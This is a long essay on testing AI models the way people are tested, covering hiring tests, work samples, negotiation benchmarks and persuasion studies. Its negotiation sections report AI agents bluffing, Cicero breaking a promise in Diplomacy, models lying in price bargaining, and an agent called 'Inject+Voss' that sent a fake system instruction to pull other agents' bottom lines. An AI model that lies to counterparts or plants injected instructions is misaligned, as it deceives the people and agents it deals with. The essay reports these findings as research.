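Some employers have changed their tests because of AI. The software company TechSmith found that AI could easily get through its usual screening, so it now interviews finalists in person and has them write code alongside an employee, according to BambooHR's *AI-Driven Interviews are Helping Push HR Leaders Further Down the Path*.

Anthropic had to redesign a take-home hiring test because its own Claude models did so well on it. The test was for engineers who make AI software run faster. Tristan Hume explains in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that applicants had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip, and they could use AI. About 1,000 people took the test over a year and a half. By May 2025, more than half of them would have done better by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the next model, Claude Opus 4,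 beat almost everyone.

Hume found where Claude Opus 4 began to struggle and made that the start of a new two-hour version. Opus 4.5 then matched the best human score within the time limit. Hume decided against banning AI, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and engineers use AI on the job. He switched to puzzles with a tiny, unusual set of programming instructions, on which Opus 4.5 did worse than people. The puzzles resemble the job less than the original test did, but Hume writes that a realistic test may no longer be an option.

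Opus 4.5 matched the best applicants on the second version, yet Anthropic still needed to hire engineers. Hume says their remaining work included difficult debugging, designing systems and finding ways to check that those systems were correct, all of which are hard to test objectively in a short time. A person with the same score could probably have learned that work, but the score wasn't evidence that the model could. Opus 4.5 is a 2025 model, and newer ones may do much more of the job, though an employer would have to find that out separately from the test.

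### Why the same score can mean less for a machine

Among people, abilities tend to go together. Someone who can explain clearly how to calm an angry customer has often had to do it. A 2023 post on the blog *Am I Stronger Yet?* quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that we naturally judge a person's wider competence from one performance. He says this habit fails with AI because its competence may be "extraordinarily narrow". Current models are far broader than the systems Brooks had in mind when he first made the argument in 2017, but their strengths and weaknesses can still combine in ways that an interviewer used to people wouldn't expect.

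In a chapter for the OECD, the computer scientist Ernest Davis warns that tests designed to distinguish between people can give misleading results for AI. An interviewer has no reason to check an ability that every applicant has. Nobody asks a prospective receptionist whether she will remember on Friday what a visitor told her on Monday, but it would be sensible to check this in a machine.

Many structured interviews also ask applicants to describe a time when they did something relevant, and an employer can check the answer with a former manager. A newly released model has no work history to describe. A truthful answer that it has never held a job would score poorly, while a plausible invented story may score well, so the interview would reward lying. Hypothetical questions avoid this problem, but ERE advises against them because AI can easily produce good answers. If businesses already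 use a model, its record there would be better evidence than its interview answers, though a new version might behave differently.

In principle, researchers could measure how well interviews predict models' job performance by interviewing many models, giving them all the same job and correlating the two sets of scores. But once they had measured how well each model does the job, they would have little need for the interview. Employers interview people because they can't hire every applicant to see who does best, but they can copy a program and try it on as many tasks as they can mark.

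Structured interviews predict people's job performance better on average than work samples do (.42 against .33), which seems to count against this. One possible reason is that a short work sample shows what people can do when they are trying hard, while job performance also depends on how much effort they make over months. An interviewer may learn something about that effort, perhaps by asking how an applicant kept a dull project going. With a program, boredom is less of a concern than whether it can handle the full range of work, and trying it on more of that work is a direct way to find out.

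### Testing the work itself

In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes him as saying that AI programs would have to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do. The fraction of those jobs that machines could do would measure progress towards human-level AI. The examples in his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, and maid and housekeeping cleaner.

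This test covers far more than any interview, and its result would matter to almost everyone. But it is enormous and mixes social and mental abilities with physical ones. An outstanding receptionist program could not clean a hotel room without a robot body. Counting the jobs that machines have taken over would not be a reliable shortcut. *Am I Stronger Yet?* points out that employers may be slow to trust a machine, the law may require a licensed person, and the figures would lag behind what AI could do. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) includes Nilsson's later qualification that the test concerns the potential to automate jobs. This avoids the delay, but someone would still have to test that potential.

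In January 2026, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of DeepLearning.AI, suggested a smaller test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). He calls it the Turing-AGI Test and defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The candidate, a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it in advance. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, getting feedback throughout. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

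Ng wants to deflate exaggerated claims that artificial general intelligence is near, and says it would be good if every system failed. He keeps the work secret because developers end up tuning their models to published tests. The Kapor–Kurzweil judges also choose their own questions, but Ng's judge can see whether the candidate learns from feedback and keeps up its performance for days. The test can also include real work with people. *Am I Stronger Yet?* found no way to turn a job with many customer interactions into a self-contained project, but live calls largely solve that problem.

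A single trial would be weak evidence of general ability. A machine that does well in a call centre may be a poor bookkeeper, and Ng doesn't say how many jobs it would have to pass. Testing each additional job takes days and requires a skilled person for comparison. Secrecy also makes scores harder to compare, since one judge may set much harder work than another.

In *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, published in One Useful Thing in November 2025, the business professor Ethan Mollick advises organisations to test models on the work they want done. Despite the title, the test he proposes consists mostly of work samples. He recommends writing realistic tasks, running each several times because a model's answers vary, and having experts assess the results.

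Mollick's main example is GDPval, an OpenAI study. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks that would take a person four to seven hours on average. AI models and other experts did the tasks, and a third group graded the results without knowing which came from AI. The best models of the time beat people at software development but lost clearly to pharmacists and estate agents. Grading took more than an hour per question. Mollick recommends repeating this kind of test several times a year as new models come out.

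Mollick also tests judgement, where there may be no agreed right answer. He asked several models to rate a business that would deliver guacamole by drone from 1 to 10, and repeated the question ten times with each model. Each was fairly consistent, but some were much more enthusiastic than others. Mollick himself would have given it 2 at most. This is useful to an employer even without knowing whether the business would succeed, because a model that consistently adds three or four points will push every decision in the same direction. Because the results are specific to the organisation's own work, they are more useful for choosing a model than for comparing general intelligence.

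### The machine as interviewer

AI can also ask the questions, which requires the different social skill of getting useful information out of someone. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel tested this with about 70,000 applicants for real entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). They randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision after evaluating the interview and a standardised test.

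The AI's interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still employed after 30 days, although professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly, and about 80% of those with a choice picked the AI. According to the Chicago Booth Review, applicants gave the AI more engaged answers, spoke more directly and used fewer filler words.

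More offers could just mean that clearer speech impressed the recruiters. The retention figure makes this less worrying, because it suggests that the additional hires were not much more likely to leave. But the figure is calculated over all applicants, so it would rise with the number of people who started work even if the AI had not helped recruiters choose better people. Thirty days is also a short time to judge retention.

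As a test of social skill, the experiment has many advantages over an interview of a machine, including a large human baseline and real consequences. But the setting favoured the AI, because job applicants want to tell an interviewer about themselves, whereas a seller in a negotiation has good reason to hide her lowest acceptable price.

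## What does a negotiation reveal about a machine?

A negotiator has to decide how much to reveal. Hiding a lowest acceptable price usually helps, but if both sides hide everything they want, they may miss a deal that suits them both. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to bargain with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Software can convert the agreed terms into points, but the same performance can look brilliant or poor depending on which points the tester counts.

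### How testers score a deal

Most experiments give each party a private list of what the possible terms are worth to it. Each party also has a *no-deal value*, *b*, which is what it gets if the talks fail. For a job applicant with a rival offer of $90,000, a salary of $95,000 is a gain of only $5,000. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of negotiation tests for language models, therefore subtracts *b* from the agreement's value to the party, *u*, to get that party's *surplus*, *s* = *u* − *b*. The two surpluses add up to the *joint value* of the deal, and a party's share is its own surplus divided by that total.

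A negotiator can do well by claiming a larger share or by finding terms that increase the total value. If price is the only issue, one side's gain is the other's loss. With several issues, both sides can gain if each gives way on what it cares about least.

Testers also record the *deal rate*, the percentage of negotiations that end in agreement, because an average over completed deals leaves out failed negotiations. A high rate isn't always good, since sometimes no possible deal would benefit both sides and a competent negotiator walks away. Zhu and colleagues excluded models that couldn't reliably walk away from such negotiations.

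Finally, the counterpart can rate the experience. Researchers call this *subjective value*, and it matters because someone who feels cheated may refuse to deal again.

### How a bluff changes the score

Suppose X and Y are negotiating over two issues. Issue A is worth 70 points to X and 30 to Y, while issue B is worth 30 to X and 70 to Y. They can split either issue, and half an issue is worth half its points. If they don't reach a deal, neither side gets anything.

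| Outcome | X | Y | Joint value | X's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They split both issues equally | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| X takes A and Y takes B | 70 | 70 | 140 | 50% |
| X bluffs, then takes A and half of B | 85 | 35 | 120 | 71% |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

To bluff, X pretends to want B as badly as Y does. When Y asks for B, X feigns reluctance, gives up half of it, and demands all of A in return. Y may well think this is a fair trade.

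The bluff is the best performance in the table if the tester counts only X's points, but it is worse than the honest trade if the tester counts joint value, because it loses 20 of the 140 available points. Both measures are reasonable. Someone selling a house to a stranger may care only about their own side, while a manufacturer choosing an agent to deal with its regular suppliers has reason to care about both sides.

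The bluff also carries risks that a single completed deal doesn't show. If honest trading always leads to a deal, X averages 70 points without bluffing, so bluffing does better only if it leads to a deal more than 82% of the time. If Y had an alternative worth 40 points, it would do better to refuse the 35. And if Y discovers the trick after the first of two deals and refuses the second, X ends up with 85 points instead of the 140 it could have earned honestly.

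### Agents that learned to bluff

Agents built by Facebook's AI researchers began to bluff in much this way without being told to. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 written negotiations in which two people divided some books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items that added up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

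A program trained to imitate these conversations wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. To improve it, the researchers had it practise against a fixed copy of the original program, rewarding it for its own points. They also had it plan ahead by drafting ten messages, simulating five continuations of the conversation for each, and sending the message with the highest expected score.

The improved agents sometimes asked for items they didn't need so they could concede them later. In one conversation, an agent that valued only the two hats first demanded everything except the ball, then settled for the hats. It scored the maximum 10 points and the person scored 6. Unlike the bluff by X, this one didn't lower the joint value, because no other division would have totaled more than 16 points. Joint value is therefore not a reliable way to detect a bluff.

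The table gives average points for the agent, then for its counterpart, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Agent | Against the imitator | Against people | Deal rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 v 5.5 | 4.7 v 5.8 | 77% |
| Imitation and planning | 7.3 v 5.1 | 5.2 v 5.4 | 72% |
| Imitation, practice and planning | 8.3 v 4.2 | 4.6 v 4.2 | 57% |

The agent with both improvements beat the imitator by a wide margin and also outscored people. Against people, though, it averaged slightly fewer points than the imitator, which had no strategic training. It outscored them only because its tough bargaining lowered their scores even more than its own. People often preferred no deal to giving in to an opponent that kept rephrasing the same demand, whereas the imitator it had practised on was more likely to yield. Of the three agents, the one that planned but had not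 practised scored the most points against people.

In 2022 Meta announced Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy. The game's seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises. Cicero predicted what the other players would do, chose its own moves and wrote messages to fit its plan. In 40 anonymous online games against people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

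Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest because they had trained it to write messages that matched its intended moves. Peter Park and colleagues disputed that description in a 2024 review of AI deception, using records of Cicero's games. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded that sea, and told Germany once England believed the promise.

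Part of the dispute is about what counts as a lie. If Cicero made a promise that matched its plan at the time and then found a better move, it would be unreliable but not dishonest. The North Sea promise is hard to excuse this way, because it conflicted with a plan Cicero had already agreed to. The ranking can't settle the matter, since Diplomacy awards the same points for a loyal victory as for a treacherous one.

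### Warmth and toughness

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had general-purpose language models bargain with each other on a platform called NegotiationArena, in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* In one game, a player with $100 had to agree with a second player on how to split it, or both got nothing. When GPT-4 played second with instructions to be cunning and insulting, it got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner. But its average payoff was about $49, much the same as without those instructions, because more of its negotiations failed. Instructions to beg and fake desperation could raise its payoff by 20%.

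*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) points out that newer models quickly made these results outdated. But a win rate that excludes failed deals will make any model that negotiates recklessly look better than it is.

A much larger competition led by MIT researchers tested warmth and toughness in AI agents. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, recruited 278 people from over 40 countries to write instructions for the agents, which then held 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The organisers scored them on the value they claimed, the joint value they created, the impression they left and how few turns they took.

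GPT-4.5 rated each agent's instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pursuing its own interests. Across all negotiations, warm agents claimed more value, created more joint value and left a better impression. They claimed more value overall because they reached agreement more often, but among completed deals in the multi-issue negotiations they earned fewer points than colder agents. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they deadlocked often enough to offset much of the gain.

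MIT Sloan describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose creator told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0", which was told to build rapport first and then use what it learned to get all the value it could, did well at both reaching deals and claiming value. The overall winner, NegoMate, succeeded largely because it prepared. Before bargaining, it worked through its goals, how important each issue was and when it should walk away.

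Vaccaro and colleagues didn't assign warmth at random, so people who wrote friendly instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. Other AI agents rated the impression each agent made, though their ratings correlated fairly well with human ratings (0.58). Each pair negotiated only once, so an agent could lose marks for leaving a bad impression, but its counterpart had no later chance to retaliate.

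Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may also matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other treats it. A tester who gives every counterpart a low no-deal value could therefore make rudeness look harmless.

### How machines do against trained people

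Zhu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 against students at the end of an MBA negotiation course. In the first exercise, each student tried to sell a property to GPT-5, and they negotiated only over price. In 68 negotiations, GPT-5 took an average of 60% of the surplus and the students 40%.

The second exercise was a job negotiation over several issues, and the students received coaching for this kind of task just beforehand. GPT-5 had extra software to help it track the other side's preferences and plan each round. The students took 54% of the surplus across 40 negotiations, a lead that could be due to chance.

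In the property negotiation, the students always sold and GPT-5 always bought, so some of GPT-5's advantage may have come from the buyer's role. There were no negotiations between students over the same property to check this. Bianchi and colleagues had found that older models generally did better as buyers than as sellers. In the job negotiation, students played both recruiter and applicant, which makes the near tie easier to interpret.

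Another exercise measured joint value. Pairs of students reached 87% of the maximum on average, while two copies of GPT-5 reached 96%. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80%, significantly less than the students, but the planning software raised this to 90%. Two copies of a model may approach a problem in the same way, which could give them an advantage over the students.

Zhu and colleagues also had 13 models negotiate with each other and used a language model to identify lies in the transcripts. Grok 4's lie rate was about 11%, compared with 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Models often lied more when price was the only issue, and the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini-high was 6% in multi-issue negotiations but 47% in price bargaining. This is probably because someone haggling over a price relies heavily on claims the other side can't check, such as a rival quote or an urgent need for cash.

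Negotiators that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the surplus, by about 1.9 percentage points for a typical difference in lying. Those with better reputations tended to get a smaller share, by about 1.8 points. A language model scored both lying and reputation. These are correlations, but they raise the same problem as the bluff by X, because conduct that helps a model in a ranking by share will tend to hurt it in a ranking by reputation or honesty. Reputation was also a poor guide to honesty. GPT-5.2 had one of the two best reputation scores and a lie rate of 34%.

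### The price of being known as a machine

A machine's results against people also depend on whether those people know it is a machine. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people divide 100 points with another person or with an AI agent based on GPT. The two sides took turns making up to three offers, and each rejection reduced what the points were worth. People offered more to other people than to the AI.

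In some sessions, the AI's earnings could go to another participant. People still didn't offer it significantly more, but they became more willing to accept unfair offers from it. They apparently gave some weight to the person who might benefit when deciding whether to reject an offer, which would leave both sides with less, but not when making one.

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports a similar penalty in a game where players were labelled "Human" or "AI". Players labelled human offered an average of 3.3 points to others with the same label and 2.4 to those labelled AI. Even players labelled AI offered less to others labelled AI. In two-player agreements, a human label added about 7p to a player's earnings. The gap was similar whether the label presented the AI as an agent in its own right or as a delegate.

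Passing for human can therefore improve a machine's results in a negotiation. Lewis and colleagues told participants that they were bargaining with other people, and few seemed to realise that they were not. The agents might have received worse offers if participants had identified them as machines, so a negotiation score means little unless the tester also reports whether the counterparts thought they were dealing with a person.

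### Do stronger models get better deals?

The most realistic evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), which describes a small marketplace with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, each with a $100 budget, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their AI agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting them again.

Anthropic ran the market four times and didn't reveal until the end which version was real. In the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later exchanged the goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. In two of the other versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, so the comparison between models comes from simulated sales of real belongings.

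People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These are substantial differences in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

Participants hardly noticed the disadvantage of having Haiku, though it showed in the prices and Anthropic let them see their results from all four versions. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. People may have judged their results mainly by which things they got and cared less about a few dollars either way. A larger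 survey might have found a modest preference for Opus.

The bargaining instructions people gave their agents made less difference than which model they had. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on prices, once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices of aggressive sellers. An agent's style did matter in the MIT competition, but the two results may not conflict. The competition had far more negotiations in which to detect an effect, and its participants refined detailed instructions over several rounds, while Anthropic's employees gave theirs in an interview of less than ten minutes.

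Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* also finds an advantage for stronger agents. In retail price negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they did when the two sides' agents were equally capable. It also describes an agent that negotiated the price of an iPhone down from about $1,000 and bought it for $900, although its user had hoped to spend $500. The user would certainly notice that mistake, but a buyer who overpays by 2% may never find out that a better price was available.

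*LLM Rationalis?* compared four language models with human negotiators and found that more capable models didn't negotiate better. The models tended to start at one extreme of the possible range and changed too little as the situation changed, while people adapted to the other side. Four models are too few to rule out a general trend, but general ability is an imperfect guide to negotiating skill. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 created less joint value than the students despite being a leading model of its time. Grok 3 had middling negotiation results even though it calculated the value of deals correctly only 15% of the time.

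A stronger model from the same company will probably get its user a somewhat better price, at least against the kinds of agent tested so far. All these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not have some of the weaknesses.

### How the score depends on the counterpart

The 2017 agent that averaged 8.3 points against a program and 4.6 against people had learned to exploit an opponent that gave in easily. A more recent example is "Inject+Voss", an agent in the MIT competition that was among the best at claiming value. It sent the other agent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from its opening bid to its final one. The message falsely promised that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answers. Whenever the other agent later proposed anything worse than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept that.

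The trick, known as prompt injection, relies on a language model's tendency to follow instructions. A person would be much less likely to fall for it, so part of the agent's score reflected a flaw in the other agents. The agent also ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left, which hurt its overall result. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) summarises research in which people, too, easily exploited language models through adversarial messages and persistence.

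A weak opponent can make a task harder. Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 sometimes made impossible offers, such as ones that required a player to pay money it didn't have. In one game, GPT-4 corrected this mistake twice but became so confused that it gave away most of its own money.

Results from negotiations between machines may not carry over to negotiations with people. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had groups of three trade coloured chips. In one version, groups of people achieved 59% of the maximum possible gain and groups of language models 62%, but the models made generous offers that other models usually accepted, while people tried to be fair and were refused more often. Programs written for the game did best, making self-interested offers that the other side often rejected. People never played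 against machines, so it is unclear whether they would have exploited the generous models or refused to deal with the selfish programs.

Round-robin tournaments reduce this problem by making every candidate face every other one. They also swap roles and turn order, because these can matter more than skill. In one of Bianchi and colleagues' trading games, GPT-4 won 76% of decisive games against Claude 2.1 when GPT-4 went second, but Claude won 72% when Claude went second. A tester who ran only one of these arrangements could have wrongly concluded that one model was clearly superior. Zhu and colleagues had each model face every other model six times in each role, for a total of 144 negotiations per model in each scenario. They then used a statistical model to adjust for the remaining advantages of role and turn order.

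A round-robin ranking applies only to the opponents in the tournament. Suppose one agent gets 80 points against soft opponents and 40 against tough ones, while another gets 60 against both. If three-quarters of the field is soft, the first agent averages 70 points and beats the second. If three-quarters is tough, it averages 50 and loses. Testers should therefore report results against each kind of opponent separately, and include people among the opponents if the agent will deal with people. The MIT competition had no human negotiators, and GPT-5 was the only model that faced the MBA students.

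Another approach is to compare the outcome with what game theory predicts. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) does this for 2,160 negotiations by nine models, using predictions of when the sides should agree, what kind of contract they should sign and how they should divide the gains. This holds every model to the same standard, but the standard assumes that the other side also plays rationally. Some people would rather get nothing than give in to a stubborn opponent, and against them a negotiator who sticks to the theory may do worse than one who understands the other person.

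## Can machines change people's minds better than people can?

Persuasion is harder to score than negotiation. A buyer can accept a price while still thinking it too high, but persuasion aims to change what the other person thinks, which researchers mostly have to measure by asking. By this measure, AI now persuades better than people, including champion debaters, at least in text conversations between strangers. Its advantage seems to come largely from how much it writes, and most of the effect on people's views fades within months.

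### Measuring a change of mind

In the standard experiment, participants rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, discuss it with a person or an AI that is trying to persuade them, and then rate it again. A control group also gives two ratings but has an unrelated chat in between. If participants are assigned at random, the groups should start out similar. The *attitude shift* is the difference between the groups' average final ratings, in percentage points (pp).

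Suppose both groups average 40 at the start. Afterwards, the people who discussed the claim average 55 and the control group averages 43. The attitude shift is 12 pp rather than 15, because the control group rose 3 points without any persuasion. People may have thought about the claim a little more, or read the question differently the second time.

Researchers still adjust for the first ratings to make the estimate more precise, as Ben Tappin, who worked on several of these experiments, explains in a correction to Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* (2025). The ratings also show who disagreed at the start and so had the most room to change their minds. But an average shift of 12 pp could mean that everyone moved 12 points, or that a quarter of the group moved 48 points and the rest didn't move.

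### Debating GPT-4

Early experiments found AI roughly as persuasive as ordinary people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States hold ten-minute written debates against GPT-4 or another participant, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly assigned side. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

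Compared with debating a person who lacked the personal data, debating GPT-4 when it had the data raised the odds of ending up closer to the opponent's view by 81%. Odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that when GPT-4 and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81). Without the data, GPT-4 did about as well as people, and human opponents were no more persuasive with the data than without it.

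The original paper concluded that the personal data had made GPT-4 more persuasive, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported a calculation error in *Author Correction*. The *p* value for the difference between GPT-4 with and without the data is 0.07, not 0.04, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Personal data may have helped, but the experiment was too small to show it. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages from language models were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

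The debate format makes the results harder to interpret, because participants argued for one side while their opponent tried to win them over to the other. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, people tended to end up more committed to the side they had argued for. The score therefore combines the opponent's influence with the effect of a person's own arguments. GPT-4 was also told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and people wrote more than it did. Later results suggest that this length limit was a considerable handicap.

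### Swaying voters

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion in politics, where opinions are usually hard to change. Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

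About two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. About a third of the US effect remained a month later. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports an effect of about 10 points on opposition voters in Canada and Poland. By comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

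Facts accounted for much of the chatbots' persuasive effect, though not equally for every candidate. In Canada, a chatbot arguing for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of participants who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points. A version instructed to avoid facts and evidence raised it by only 2.5. When the chatbot argued for his rival, Mark Carney, the same instructions made no clear difference to how participants said they would vote.

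Lin and colleagues didn't test human persuaders, so their results can't show whether AI is more persuasive than people. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, a 2025 analysis that pooled seven studies found AI and people about equally persuasive on average. The individual results varied widely, depending on the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. Most of the human persuaders in this kind of research were ordinary survey participants with little training in persuasion.

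### AI against the experts

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much stronger human opponents. The paper appeared in June 2026, and a November revision added a long-term follow-up. It covers four studies with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The researchers registered their plans for all four before collecting data.

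In the first three studies, each participant rated one of ten positions on UK policy, then chatted by text with a partner for a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether the partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI did the persuading, instructed to rely on facts and evidence, a strategy that had worked best in earlier research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 were the most persuasive, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*.

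| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their attitude shift (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

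The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion tournament. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten issues, picking those they expected to argue most persuasively. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. In every group except the random laypeople, the best persuader won £1,000.

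The coaching tool let returning debaters practise against the AI and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved by only 1.0 pp, which could be due to chance. The 4.1 pp in the table is how far they trailed the AI in the same study after coaching, compared with 6.0 pp before.

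No individual did convincingly better than the AI. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 percentage points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the first two studies. Each debater had only about 20 conversations per study, so the statistical method pulled individual estimates towards the group average and probably made people look more alike than they were. An analysis without this adjustment found three cases out of 318 in which someone appeared to beat the AI. If everyone had been as good as the AI, chance would have produced about 16 such cases.

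The AI led on all ten issues. Its lead was 8.7 percentage points among people who began fairly opposed to the position and 3.7 points among those who already leaned towards it. People in the second group had less room to move further towards it, which tends to shrink the difference between any two persuaders.

### Raising money

The fourth study measured donations, because people can agree with someone on a survey without giving up any money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The AI was instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

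Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI increased it by 21.3p, so the AI led by 14.7 percentage points of the bonus. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. Clark reports a lead of 10.8 percentage points, the figure in the June version.

The choice of charity favoured the canvassers, because they worked for a firm that knew the cause well, but the text chat may have put them at a disadvantage. Professional persuaders may depend on tone of voice or on noticing when a listener is losing interest, and a typed conversation gives little chance to use either. Giving away some of an unexpected £1 is also easier than signing up for a monthly payment.

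### Slowing the machine down

In the first study, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second. The AI therefore had much higher *throughput*, the amount of text a candidate produces in a given time. To test whether this explained its lead, Hackenburg and colleagues added a restricted AI to the second study. They delayed its replies by about 92 seconds and aimed for an average of 51 words.

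Language models don't keep to word limits reliably, so the researchers set a new target each day:

target = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

*E* is the intended average length, *p* is the share of the planned sample already collected, and *M* is the AI's average length so far. If the AI had averaged 60 words by the halfway point, the next target would be (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words, so that shorter messages later would make up for the longer ones at the start. The actual final average was 55 words.

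The restricted AI only tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by 4.2 percentage points. The restriction changed message length and reply speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Long messages have room for more arguments, and instant replies may give a listener less time to think of objections.

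Hackenburg and colleagues favour an explanation based on the number of checkable factual claims. The restriction cut these from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Listeners' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in attitude shift.

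This is strong evidence that volume matters, but the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, which implies a total of four or five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and still did no better. When the paper's statistical analysis includes the restricted AI, people are 1.4 percentage points more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, although that difference could be due to chance. Good debaters may choose their claims better, or persuade in ways that counting claims doesn't capture.

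It is also unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. Listeners might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without examining the claims. Human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

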